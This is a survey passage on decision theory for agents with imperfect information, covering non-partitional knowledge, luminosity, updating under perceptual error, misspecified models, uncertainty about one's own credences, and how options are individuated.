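Expected value theory needs no changes for an agent that makes errors of perception, if the agent knows how often it makes them. Suppose a mushroom picker knows that one mushroom in ten is poisonous. Poisonous mushrooms look poisonous to her 90% of the time, and edible ones look poisonous to her 20% of the time. If a mushroom looks poisonous, the chance that it is poisonous is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or 1/3. If it looks edible, the chance is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4%. Her evidence is how the mushroom looks to her, and she is never wrong about that, though she may still eat a poisonous mushroom.

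The trouble starts when an agent can't tell what its evidence is, or draws no conclusion from a signal that fails to arrive.

### Signals that the agent does not miss

In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, which first circulated in 1989, Geanakoplos (2021) imagines that a decaying ozone layer would give off gamma rays. Scientists who detected the rays would investigate and work out the cause. If there were no rays, the scientists might not think to look for them, so they would stay unsure whether the ozone was decaying. Sherlock Holmes would have noticed that there were no rays, as he noticed that a dog had not barked in the night.

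We can describe such agents with a possibility correspondence, a function P that assigns to each state ω the set P(ω) of states the agent considers possible when ω is the actual state. For the scientists, P(decaying) = {decaying} and P(intact) = {decaying, intact}. Information is partitional if every state ω belongs to P(ω) and any two of these sets are either identical or have no states in common. The scientists' information is not partitional, because their two sets differ but overlap.

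Piccione and Rubinstein's traveler has the same problem. He recognizes the first intersection but not the second, so when he doesn't recognize an intersection, he could work out that he is at the second.

If the scientists understood their own habits, they could infer from their uncertainty that the ozone is intact, since they would be sure of the decay if it were happening. Geanakoplos points out that an agent aware of its errors can always reason this way. It replaces P(ω) with the set of all states in which it would have considered the same states possible. These new sets always form a partition, which brings back the harmless case. The agents in the next few examples instead conditionalize on P(ω) and choose whatever then has the highest expected value.

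### Free information that lowers expected value

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected value for an agent that conditionalizes on it and then chooses the best act. The theorem assumes partitional information. Rubinstein proves a version of it in two steps. First, the value of a plan is the sum, over all cells, of the cell's probability times the plan's expected value in that cell, so an agent that does what is best in each cell carries out the best plan. Second, as with better memory, finer information leaves every old plan available, so the best available plan is at least as good as before.

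The first step fails if the sets overlap. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a bet pays 1.2 in state 2 and loses 1 in the others. Without information, the bet is worth (1.2 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.27, so the agent declines. Now suppose it receives some information and takes it at face value:

| Real state | States considered possible | Expected gain from the bet | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
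| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.1 | −1 |

The informed agent accepts in every state and loses about 0.27 on average. It never believes anything false, but it counts state 2 in its favor three times.

In Rubinstein's version, the bet pays $3 or loses $2, and a seller wants a buyer to accept it. The seller promises free information. In state 1 the buyer will hear that state 3 has not occurred, and in state 3 that state 1 has not occurred. A buyer who thought about the seller's rule would realize in both cases that he should refuse. A buyer who accepts has not thought about the rule, and many people make the same mistake when they take information from an interested party.

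This agent fails two of the tests of a coherent analysis. Its best plan, with an expected value of 0.4, is to accept only when it is certain of state 2, but when it has to act, it accepts every time. It can also suffer a sure loss. Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent a bet before the agent receives any information. The bet gains 0.75 in states 1 and 3 and loses 1.45 in state 2. Its expected value is about 0.02, so the agent accepts. The agent later accepts the original bet too, and the two together lose 0.25 in every state. The bookmaker makes the same offers whatever the state, so he doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't.

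Misreadings of this kind also allow trades that careful reasoning would rule out. Suppose a ticket pays 1 in state 2 and nothing otherwise. An owner with no information values it at 1/3, while our agent always values it at 1/2 or more, so they can trade at 0.35. Each knows what the other thinks the ticket is worth, and neither sees a reason to reconsider. Rubinstein shows that such a trade can't happen between two people who start with the same credences and have partitional information, however different that information is. If their disagreement about the ticket were common knowledge (each knew of it, knew that the other knew, and so on), they could not both be right about its average value.

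### When faulty inference does no harm

Information can be safe without being partitional. Geanakoplos proves that free information never lowers an agent's expected value if the agent's possibility sets satisfy three conditions:

- Nondelusion: the agent always considers the real state possible.
- Knowing that you know: if the agent considers a state possible, then in that state it would also rule out everything it rules out now.
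- Nestedness: any two possibility sets are either completely separate or one contains the other.

If any condition fails, the agent would make at least one decision better without the information. The next table applies the conditions to five agents.

| Agent | Nondelusion | Knowing that you know | Nestedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ozone scientists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bettor with three states | Yes | Yes | No |
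| Someone who considers 2 and 3 possible in state 2, and everything possible in states 1 and 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone who reads a meter to within one unit | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who reads two-digit numbers backward, so that 43 looks like 34 | No | No | Yes |

If the three states are equally likely, the agent in the third row loses money on a bet that pays 3 in state 3 and loses 2 otherwise. It declines the bet in states 1 and 3, where it considers all three states possible. In state 2 it thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it accepts and loses 2.

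The conditions are enough because the same argument can be repeated until it covers every state. In the states where the agent considers everything possible, it does what it would have done without information, so it loses nothing. The conditions ensure that the other states divide into separate regions, and that the agent always knows when it is in one of them. The argument then applies within each region. The scientists, for example, act as if they had no information when the ozone is intact, and do better than that when it is decaying.

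Even wishful memory can therefore be harmless. Rubinstein describes a student who remembers passing an exam but forgets failing it. With one exam, the student is in the same position as the scientists. With two exams, nestedness fails, because someone who passed only the first and someone who passed only the second both consider it possible that they passed both. Suppose all four combinations of results are equally likely, and a bet pays 1.2 to a student who passed both exams and costs the others 1. Students who passed exactly one exam think they have an even chance of having passed the other, so they accept. A student who failed both declines. The average result is (1.2 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.2, so a student with no information would do better by declining.

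Under the three conditions, unlike with partitional information, an agent can still depart from the best plan. Suppose the student with one exam can take a bet that pays 2 after a pass and loses 1 after a fail. The best plan is to accept only when remembering a pass, which is worth 1 on average. But after a fail the student has no memory of the result, thinks a pass is as likely as a fail, and accepts. Accepting in both cases is worth 0.5 on average, the same as with no information, so the information does no harm.

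### A driver who fails to recognize the second exit

The absent-minded driver's best plan is action-optimal, but Board's counterexample shows that a best plan may not be action-optimal when information is not partitional. Board also proves that, with such information, a better-informed agent may do worse than a less informed one.

A best plan fails the test if we give Piccione and Rubinstein's traveler the usual payoffs of 0 at the first exit, 4 at the second and 1 at the motel. His best plan is to continue when he is sure he is at the first exit and leave when he is unsure. This plan always takes him home.

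Suppose that when he reaches the second exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, since his plan takes him to both. Leaving is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. If he continues, he expects to get 4 if this is the first exit, because he would leave at the next one, and 1 if this is the second. Continuing is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so he abandons the best plan and ends up at the motel.

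How badly this goes depends on how wrong he is. If his credence that he is at the first exit is below 3/7, he still leaves as planned. Piccione and Rubinstein's traveler, who puts it at 10%, gets home. For a driver who puts it at 1/2 and can randomize, the only action-optimal plan is to continue with probability 1/3 when unsure. Its expected payoff is 3, compared with 4 for the best plan. The earlier proof that the best plan is action-optimal required his beliefs on the road to match how often he visits each exit. Here they don't, because he is never at the first exit when he feels unsure.

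### The unmarked clock

The driver and the scientists could correct their mistakes by thinking harder. The philosopher Timothy Williamson devised a case in which this may be impossible. You glance at an unmarked clock with one pointer, which can be in any of twelve positions. Your eyesight lets you locate the pointer to within one position. If it is at 11, you can rule out everything except 10, 11 and 12, and if it is at 12, you can rule out everything except 11, 12 and 1.

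Williamson argues that you don't know exactly which positions you can rule out. If so, you can't correct for this by reasoning that the pointer must be at 11 because only a pointer at 11 leaves 10, 11 and 12 open. Suppose the pointer is at 11, so you can rule out 1. You know that you couldn't rule out 1 if the pointer were at 12. So if you knew that you could rule out 1, you could also rule out 12. But you can't rule out 12, so you don't know that you can rule out 1.

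This argument conflicts with the condition that if you know something, you know that you know it. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) notes that some philosophers keep the condition and instead deny that you know the limits of your eyesight so precisely. In Gallow's terms, internalists hold that you can always tell from your evidence what your total evidence is, and externalists deny this.

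Externalists have to say what you should believe after looking at the clock. Suppose you conditionalize on the three positions you can't rule out, and someone lets you bet $1 at even odds on whether the pointer's position is odd or even. If the pointer is at 11, you are left with 10, 11 and 12, so you are 2/3 confident that the position is even, and you bet on even and lose. You lose wherever the pointer is, because both its neighbors have the opposite parity.

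### Conditionalizing on what one has learned

One response is to change what the agent conditionalizes on. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalization maximizes the expected accuracy of an agent's credences, meaning their closeness to the truth. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that their proof requires the agent to be certain that it will learn a claim exactly when the claim is true. This is a strong requirement, since it might be raining in Singapore without your hearing about it when you turn on the radio.

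Schoenfield proves that when you learn a claim, the most accurate rule in general is to conditionalize on the fact that you learned it, instead of on the claim itself. Matthias Hild had defended the same rule in 1998 with a Dutch book argument. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups and you guess the middle one. Your opponent then lifts an empty outer cup, choosing at random if both are empty. If you conditionalize on the fact that the ball is not under that cup, your credence in the middle cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever outer cup your opponent lifts. If you conditionalize on having learned that the left cup is empty, your credence stays at 1/3, because your opponent was twice as likely to lift the left cup if the ball was under the right cup as if it was under the middle one.

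Gallow uses an example from Bernhard Salow to show what is wrong with an answer of 1/2. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and your credence is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under the middle cup if you are popular, and otherwise under one of the outer cups at random. The friend then lifts an empty outer cup. On that answer, your credence rises to 1/2 whichever outer cup is lifted. You can repeat the procedure to raise it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. This is clearly not inquiry, and it violates Reflection because you know before each round how much more confident you will be after it.

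Hild and Schoenfield's rule prevents this, but it has a strange result in the clock case. You are left with 10, 11 and 12 as the possible positions only when the pointer is at 11, so conditionalizing on having learned that it is at one of those three makes you certain that it is at 11. You would always be right if you could follow the rule. But someone whose eyesight is accurate only to within one position can't follow it reliably, and would often become certain of the wrong position.

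### Planning for one's own mistakes

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) distinguish between following a rule and planning to follow it. The most accurate rule is to believe every truth and no falsehoods, but planning to follow it is a bad idea because you would have to guess what is true and then be certain of your guess. They therefore compare rules by how accurate your credences will probably be if you plan to follow them, given that you may make mistakes in following them.

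For the clock, they assume that you guess the pointer's position and are equally likely to be right, one position too low or one position too high. The best plan is then to conditionalize on the pointer being at one of the three positions centered on your guess, giving each a credence of 1/3. If you planned to be certain of the exact position, you would be wrong two times in three.

This model also removes the sure loss from betting on odd or even. If your guess is 11, you are 2/3 confident that the position is even. Your guess is off by one two times in three, which puts the pointer at an even position, so you win two bets out of three. The losing bettor had to be wrong about the parity every time, which required a reliable link between the real position and their beliefs that a person with inexact vision doesn't have.

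Gallow reached a similar view by a different route. He imagines that a screen shows you a number and that you try to press the matching button, but your hands shake. Each button changes your credences in a way you chose beforehand, and you can't tell which button you pressed. You should set up each button according to what the screen probably showed, given that you pressed that button. If experience might teach you any of several lessons f, your new credence in H after making update e should be

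the sum, over all f, of P(H | experience taught f) × P(experience taught f | you made update e).

Suppose the clock has four equally likely positions, and you make the right update 80% of the time and each neighboring one 10% of the time. After making the update for position 2, you should be 80% confident in position 2 and 10% confident in each of positions 1 and 3. Gallow proves that his rule always satisfies Reflection, so it never lets you raise your confidence in a claim by a method that works whether or not the claim is true. If you are certain to make the right update, his rule gives the same results as Hild and Schoenfield's.

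Sometimes the best plan doesn't amount to conditionalizing on any set of states. In another of Isaacs and Russell's cases, you are waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. You always recognize your friend, but half the time you also take the stranger for your friend. The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is your friend if it is, and to be certain that it is a stranger if it is a stranger. This is because out of 100 such meetings, you will think you see your friend 75 times and be right 50 times. The plan that seems natural is instead to be certain when it is your friend and to stay at 1/2 when it is a stranger. The best plan makes you less confident when it is your friend, even though you always recognize your friend, because you can mistake a stranger for your friend but not the reverse.

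Gallow takes the agent's possible evidence as given and asks how to respond to it. Isaacs and Russell start with the agent's tendency to make mistakes, and they count a set of states as evidence only if the best plan treats it as evidence. Their approach also covers people who end up with credences they didn't plan to have. Suppose your brother is in a music competition, and winning it would give him a 90% chance of a place at a conservatory. You are too emotional to sustain any credence except 0, 0.5 or 1 that he will get a place. If he wins the competition, should you aim for 1 or 0.5?

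The answer depends on how we measure accuracy. The Brier score, which squares the distance between a credence and the truth, gives certainty an expected penalty of 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 a penalty of 0.25, so certainty is better. A logarithmic score puts an infinite penalty on being certain of a falsehood, so 0.5 is better. For the clock and the friend, the same plan is best on every standard measure. Someone who has to act on their credence about the brother could decide by considering the stakes. Certainty would do little harm when choosing a card to send him, but it could be ruinous when deciding whether to bet their house on his getting in.

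### Models that leave out the truth

So far, apart from the person who reads numbers backward, the agents have considered the truth possible before they received any information. Geanakoplos notes that people can't imagine some states of the world, and these states belong to none of their possibility sets. Others can also give an agent false beliefs. In *The Deception of the Greeks*, Board points out that a player in a standard game tree can be unsure what an opponent did but can never rule out what the opponent really did, so the tree can't represent deception.

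An agent whose model excludes the truth can still maximize expected value within the model. Suppose a baker can charge $2 or $3 for a loaf. In fact, 80% of customers buy at $2 and 40% at $3, so she would earn $1.60 per customer at the lower price and $1.20 at the higher one. But she is certain that the price makes no difference to how many people buy. She charges $3, sees that 40% of customers buy, and concludes that a lower price would earn her only $0.80. Her model fits everything she observes, and $3 is the best choice by her own beliefs, so she keeps charging it and never discovers that she is losing $0.40 per customer.

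Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's theory of Berk–Nash equilibrium, published in 2016, describes the behavior such an agent can settle into. In equilibrium, the agent believes whichever of the models it considers possible best fits the data its own behavior produces, and it behaves optimally according to that model. A model's fit is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what happens. The baker who charges $3 is in such an equilibrium.

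The best-fitting model can also change with what the agent does. Suppose the baker instead believes that raising the price from $2 to $3 loses her 25% of all customers, when it really loses her 40%. At $2, she sells to 80% and earns $1.60. She expects to sell to 55% at $3 and earn $1.65, so she raises the price. She then sells to only 40% and earns $1.20. She concludes that 65% would buy at $2, which would earn her $1.30, so she lowers the price again and the cycle repeats.

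Like the absent-minded driver without a coin, she has no stable choice unless she can mix her options. If she charges $2 to 60% of her customers and $3 to the rest, her best-fitting model has 75% of customers buying at $2 and 50% at $3. Both prices then seem to earn $1.50 per customer, so she has no reason to change. She actually earns an average of $1.44, less than the $1.60 she would earn by always charging $2.

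This second baker's model predicts sales of 75% and 50%, but she sees 80% and 40%, so unlike the first baker, she has evidence that something is wrong. But conditionalization can't lead her to the truth, because it never raises a credence of zero. To find it, she would have to notice that even her best model fits badly and think of one she hadn't considered.

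## Not knowing one's own beliefs and values

An agent can be wrong or unsure about its own credences and values, as well as about the world. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely deny being racist but, in experiments, choose between otherwise identical résumés according to the racial associations of the name. Roush follows Frank Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act, and on this view these people are wrong about what they believe. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, mention people who think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and are surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. They add that nobody can reliably feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

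An agent's credences and values determine which act has the highest expected value, so an agent that doesn't know them may not know what decision theory recommends.

### Why hardly any condition is luminous

A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, the person it concerns is in a position to know that it does. Feeling cold seems an obvious example. In *Cognitive homelessness*, Williamson argues that we have no "cognitive home in which everything lies open to our view", though he describes the temptation to believe in one. Descartes located such a home in one's own mind.

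Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out his argument step by step. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold, so she knows that she does whenever she is in a position to know it. She notices no change from one millisecond to the next. These claims about her can't all be true:

- She feels cold at dawn but not at noon.
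- Luminosity: whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
- Margin for error: if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn. Luminosity implies that she knows this, and the margin for error then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this reasoning some 20 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Williamson keeps the margin for error and rejects luminosity.

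His reason is that a belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have held it when it was false. Suppose a prankster has put a screen that shows rain outside your window. It really is raining, but you don't know this, because you would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, if the woman is about to stop feeling cold, she could easily go on believing that she feels cold for a moment after she stops, so she doesn't know now that she feels cold.

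In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) objects that the argument assumes that a feeling and one's beliefs about it can fail to match even after ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would accept. Perhaps believing that one feels cold is part of feeling cold, at least for someone who is paying attention, so that the two end together. Srinivasan replies that the argument still works for degrees of confidence. The woman's confidence fades gradually, so she is almost as confident just after she stops feeling cold as just before. This reply depends on an empirical assumption about how human beliefs change, and it might not apply to a creature whose confidence changes more abruptly.

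The argument extends to almost any condition, including being rational or having an obligation, except trivial ones such as conditions that never hold. In *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008), Williamson argues that one can always know whether one is complying with a rule only if the rule is trivial. An agent might therefore understand decision theory perfectly and still be unsure which act it recommends. We can take this possibility seriously without accepting all of Williamson's argument, since people who decide in a hurry have no time for ideal reflection.

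### A bet that Jane cannot win

An agent's decision situation consists of its actual credences, values and available acts. Isaacs and Levinstein compare two bets to show what can go wrong when an agent is unsure about its decision situation.

Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain. Someone offers her a bet that wins her $2 if it stays dry and loses her $1 if it rains. She accepts, and it rains. This is bad luck, because it could have stayed dry even if her credences had been exactly the same.

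Now suppose that Jane is only half sure that her credence in rain is 1/2. She is offered a new bet that pays $2 if her credence is not 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is. Accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so by the standard rule she should accept. But her credence is in fact 1/2, so she loses $1, as she would in any world where she had the same credences.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that a rational decision can turn out badly, but that it cannot be guaranteed to. According to their Anti-Futility principle, a rational agent will not choose A over B if, given the agent's actual decision situation, A must lead to a worse outcome than B. Jane violates this principle by accepting the bet about her credence.

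Anti-Futility is stronger than the familiar rule against choosing an act that is worse in every possible state. Accepting the bet is not worse in every state, because Jane would win if her credence in rain were 0.6. Anti-Futility ignores such possibilities, which the standard rule gives weight to. The same conflict can arise for any agent that is unsure about its decision situation, because someone can always offer the agent a bet on what that situation is.

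### Using credences conditional on the actual situation

Isaacs and Levinstein keep Anti-Futility and change the rule. In Savage's formula for expected value, they replace the agent's credences with its credences conditional on its actual decision situation, d. If c(ω) is the agent's credence that ω is the actual world, and u(a, ω) is the value of act a in that world, the new rule is to choose the act with the highest

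sum, over all ω, of c(ω | the decision situation is d) × u(a, ω).

This is called self-confident decision theory because the agent acts as if it were certain of its decision situation, however unsure it really is. The same change works for causal and evidential decision theory.

Jane's decision situation includes a credence of 1/2 in rain. Conditional on this, she is certain to lose the bet about her credence, so accepting is worth −1 and she should refuse. If her credence had been 0.6, accepting would have been worth 2. The formula depends on the credences Jane has, so it gives these results whether or not she knows them.

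By her own credences, Jane should expect to do better under this rule. She thinks there is an even chance that her credence is 1/2, in which case she refuses and gains nothing, and an even chance that it isn't, in which case she accepts and gains 2. Her expected gain is therefore 1, compared with 0.5 if she always accepts.

Isaacs and Levinstein generalize this point with Good's theorem about free information. The possible decision situations divide the possible worlds into separate cells. An agent expects its credences conditional on the true cell to lead to choices at least as good as its unconditional credences would, even if it never learns which cell is true.

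They note that this holds only for the credences the agent has now. In another situation it would have different credences, and if it distrusts those, it may not expect conditioning them to help. The theorem also assumes that states are independent of acts. When they aren't, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the conditional credences must still be better to act on, because the agent should expect them to be at least as accurate. But in Conitzer's button game, a causal decision theorist with an accurate credence about the coin earned less than one with a mistaken credence, so greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better choices.

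### Whether Jane is irrational or only uninformed

Roush had argued earlier that a loss like Jane's shows a lack of knowledge, not a failure of rationality. Jane's credence could have been different, just as a coin could have landed differently. If a coin has already landed heads under someone's hand, a bet on tails is certain to lose, but it may still be reasonable. Jane's loss seems inevitable only to someone who already knows her credence. The usual Dutch book test lets the bookmaker know the agent's credences, but this is fair only if the agent knows them too.

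Isaacs and Levinstein can answer that Jane's credences, unlike a coin, help determine what she should do. They say that agents should not also act as if they were certain of their own height, because height is not part of the standard apparatus of decision theory. They would accept such a rule, though, for an agent built to respond to its height.

They also describe a pair of bets that guarantees Jane a loss even if the bookmaker knows no more about her credence than she does. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 (high) or 0.4 (low), and she considers the two equally likely whether or not it rains. The bookmaker always offers her the same two tickets for 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

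If her credence is high, she values the rain ticket at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 cents, and the dry ticket at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 cents. She buys only the rain ticket, which can't win because her credence is high. If her credence is low, the values are reversed, and she buys only the dry ticket, which again can't win. Under the self-confident rule, she would value the ticket that can't win at nothing and the other at 40 cents:

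| Rule | High, rain | High, dry | Low, rain | Low, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ |
| Self-confident | −25¢ | +75¢ | +75¢ | −25¢ |

The comparison with the hidden coin doesn't explain this loss, because Jane loses whatever her credence turns out to be. Roush argues that agents who are unsure of their beliefs are safe from sure loss if, other things being equal, supposing that they have a certain credence in a claim leaves their actual credence in it unchanged. Jane loses even though she meets this condition. If her credence in rain is 0.4, for example, it stays at 0.4 when she supposes that it is high. Roush's argument covers bets at whatever odds the agent considers fair, but here the prices are fixed and Jane's credence determines which ticket she buys.

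Roush's account of belief raises another difficulty for the self-confident rule. If a credence is just a disposition to bet, an agent that will bet at any odds that its credence in rain is 1/2 is certain that its credence is 1/2. No agent could then follow the rule while unsure of its credence. Isaacs and Levinstein reply by treating an agent's confidence as partly separate from its preferences. On their view, an agent can consider other decision situations possible without taking them into account in its preferences. They prove that, under suitable conditions, we can assign such an agent definite credences and values.

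### Following a rule without knowing what it recommends

The philosopher Frank Jackson wrote in 1991 that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. Self-confident decision theory often fails this requirement. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a self-confident agent will stake her life to win a nickel by betting that she is in the decision situation she is actually in. She may expect to die and have no idea why she accepted the bet.

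They reply that the standard rule fails the requirement too. Suppose someone is very confident that it will rain but has little idea how confident she is. The standard rule recommends accepting an even bet on rain because her credence is high, but she can't tell that it is high. Since no theory can always provide the guidance Jackson wants, they see no reason to give up the rule that wins more bets.

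But a credence can guide someone who doesn't know that they have it. A person who is confident of rain takes an umbrella without first checking how confident she is. Nothing in Jane's view of the bet, by contrast, gives her a reason to refuse it. Guidance also comes in degrees, so some theories may guide better than others even though none guides perfectly.

Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that their rule is sometimes the easier one to follow. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks that he probably isn't a psychopath, but that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Isaacs and Levinstein add that he is unsure whether he wants psychopaths dead. He does want this, and pressing the button wouldn't make him a psychopath, so causal decision theory recommends pressing it.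 Since Paul doesn't know his own values, he can't tell that the theory recommends this.

Under the self-confident rule, Paul can work out that he should not press without knowing whether he wants psychopaths dead. If he does, that is strong evidence that he is a psychopath himself, so pressing would probably kill him. If he doesn't, pressing would bring about something he doesn't want.

Their example for evidential decision theory concerns Susan, who prefers any cigarette to none but isn't sure which of two brands she prefers. She is convinced that people who prefer one of the brands are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer, but she isn't sure which brand she believes this about. In fact it is Camels, the brand she prefers. If someone offers her a Camel, evidential theory recommends refusing, because accepting would be evidence that she prefers Camels and so may have the condition.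 But she can't tell that the theory recommends this. The self-confident calculation takes her actual preference as given, so accepting provides no further evidence about it. She can therefore work out that she should smoke, whichever brand she prefers.

These examples support only the modest claim that neither rule is always harder to follow. Paul and Susan can find the answer because it is the same whatever their credences and values turn out to be. Jane should refuse if her credence is 1/2 and accept if it isn't, so to follow the rule deliberately she would have to guess. If she guesses correctly with probability r in either case, trying to follow it is worth

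0.5 × 2r − 0.5 × (1 − r) = 1.5r − 0.5.

If she is right half the time, this is 0.25, half of what she expects from always accepting. Trying to follow the self-confident rule is better than always accepting only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. Isaacs and Russell's distinction between following a rule and planning to follow it applies here too, because Jane would do better if she followed the self-confident rule but may do worse if she plans to.

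The rule works better when someone else can build it into the agent. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a robot servant, Hal, whose designer can't make it certain of its own credences but can choose how it turns credences and values into acts. If the designer makes Hal self-confident, Hal gains the benefits of self-knowledge without having it. They conclude that self-confidence would be good for us as well. But in this case only the designer uses the theory to make a decision. Hal's case therefore supports self-confidence as a standard for evaluating or designing a decision procedure, but less clearly as advice for Jane.

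### Whether a norm has to be usable

Philosophers have a similar dispute about what people ought to do in general. Perspectivists say this depends on a person's own perspective, while objectivists say it depends on all the facts, including those the person can't know. *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* defends perspectivism by arguing that a normative theory must at least sometimes be able to guide action, which would be impossible if objectivism were true. The paper takes being guided by a theory to mean reasoning correctly from it to an act.

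Jane's refusal would not count as guidance by this standard, because she cannot reason her way to it. But Paul does reason from self-confident decision theory to the right act, so the theory can guide people some of the time. To rule out the theory, a critic would need the stronger claim that a norm must be usable whenever it applies.

Some philosophers reject such claims. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* distinguishes two readings of the idea that norms must be able to guide us, and argues that the reading perspectivists need is false if people ought to do only what they can. *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle ‘Ought-Implies-Can’* (Hughes 2018) denies that moral obligations must always give guidance. If Williamson is right that obligations are not luminous, then on any nontrivial theory people will sometimes have obligations they can't know about.

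Defenders of accessible norms can instead resist Williamson's argument. Smithies holds that the mental states that determine a person's evidence are transparent, meaning the person can always know whether they are in them. If all credences and values were transparent and agents took full advantage of this, they would be certain of their decision situations, and the two rules would always agree for them. The self-confident rule would still matter for people who misjudge themselves.

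A weaker requirement makes usability one merit among several. Väyrynen, in *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance*, considers the principle that, other things being roughly equal, an ethical theory is better the more adequate its guidance. If we apply this to decision theory, self-confident theory can make up for being hard to use by leading to better results. But in Jane's case the two merits are not independent, because she gets the better results only if she can follow the rule reliably enough.

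## Options the agent cannot identify or tell apart

An agent can know its own credences and values and still be unable to carry out its best act, because it can't tell which of its movements would be that act. Suppose an agent faces two identical buttons. One wins £100, the other wins nothing, and the agent has no idea which is which. It can take £60 instead of pressing either.

| | Left button wins (probability 0.5) | Right button wins (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
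|---|---|---|---|
| Press the left button | £100 | £0 | £50 |
| Press the right button | £0 | £100 | £50 |
| Take the £60 | £60 | £60 | £60 |
| Press the winning button | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the last row belongs in the table, the agent should press the winning button. It can physically do this, since it can press either button and one of them wins, but it can't follow the instruction. Without the last row, the agent should take the £60. The advice therefore depends on what we count as an option.

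An agent can know exactly what each option is and still be unable to perceive the difference between one and the next, as with two cups of coffee when one contains a few more grains of sugar. A series of choices that each seem harmless can then leave it with something it clearly dislikes.

### One act under several descriptions

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a blueberry bush but can't rule out that the berries are poisonous tutsan berries. Eating a berry from the bush and eating a blueberry are the same act under two descriptions, but the second has a higher expected value because a person who eats a blueberry is almost certain not to be poisoned. The second description is faulty because it assumes a fact that the agent doesn't know, as does "press the winning button".

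A description can also contain too little. "Eat something" doesn't specify whether the person eats a berry or a cracker from their bag. A good list of options has to distinguish all the acts the agent can choose between, without relying on anything the agent is unsure of.

Requiring the agent to be certain that it can perform an act doesn't exclude pressing the winning button, because the agent is certain that it can do that. Schwarz discusses a stricter requirement, that the agent could become certain that it will perform the act just by deciding to. Pressing the left button meets this requirement, at least if we ignore the chance of sudden paralysis, but pressing the winning button doesn't.

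Once the options are "left" and "right", the agent is uncertain only about the world, and expected value theory applies as usual. But the agent must still be able to tell the buttons apart. Suppose the agent instead gets two presses and wins the prize by pressing each button once. An agent that can tell left from right always wins. If someone shuffles the buttons between presses, it wins only half the time. The labels give the agent more plans to choose from, as colored exits did for the absent-minded driver, even though they carry no information about the prize.

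The list of options can matter even when the agent can identify every act on it. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) discusses a professor who has to accept or decline an invitation to write an article. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. The professor tends to procrastinate, and thinks there is only a 10% chance of writing the article after accepting. If the options are "accept" and "decline", accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the professor should decline. If we divide accepting into "accept and write" and "accept and don't write", the best option is to accept and write, so the professor should accept.

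### Acts that an agent may fail to perform

Suppose seeing a film is worth 10 to you, reading at home is worth 6, and a wasted walk to the bus stop is worth 0. You think there is a 50% chance of a bus strike, which would stop you getting to the cinema. The expected value of going to the film is still 10, because the calculation covers only cases where you get there. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) uses a similar example to argue that the standard rule works only for acts that an agent cannot fail to perform, and that no such acts exist.

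One remedy is to evaluate trying to go instead of going. Trying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so you should stay home and read. But Pollock argues that people can't always try. If someone throws a wooden block into an incinerator and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you do would count as trying. You may also be unable to try to paint a particular block in a pile because you don't know which one it is.

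Pollock therefore gives an act A the value

P(you can try A) × [expected value of trying A − expected value of doing nothing, given that you can try A],

where "doing nothing" means trying none of the alternatives.

The subtraction matters when you will receive something whatever you do. Suppose you get $10 in any case. Act A would add $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Act B would add $1 for certain. Discounting the totals would make A worth 0.5 × $20 = $10 and B worth $11. Discounting only the gains makes A worth $5 and B worth $1, which correctly ranks A above B.

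The condition "given that you can try A" also keeps the formula from counting money you already have as a benefit of A. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill, and A is the pointless act of turning that bill around in your hand. You can try A only if you have won, and then you have $20 whether you try it or do nothing, so the formula correctly gives A a value of zero.

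Pollock proves that ranking acts by this formula gives the same order as ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try A" by their expected value. When you can't try A, you do nothing under the policy, so you gain nothing.

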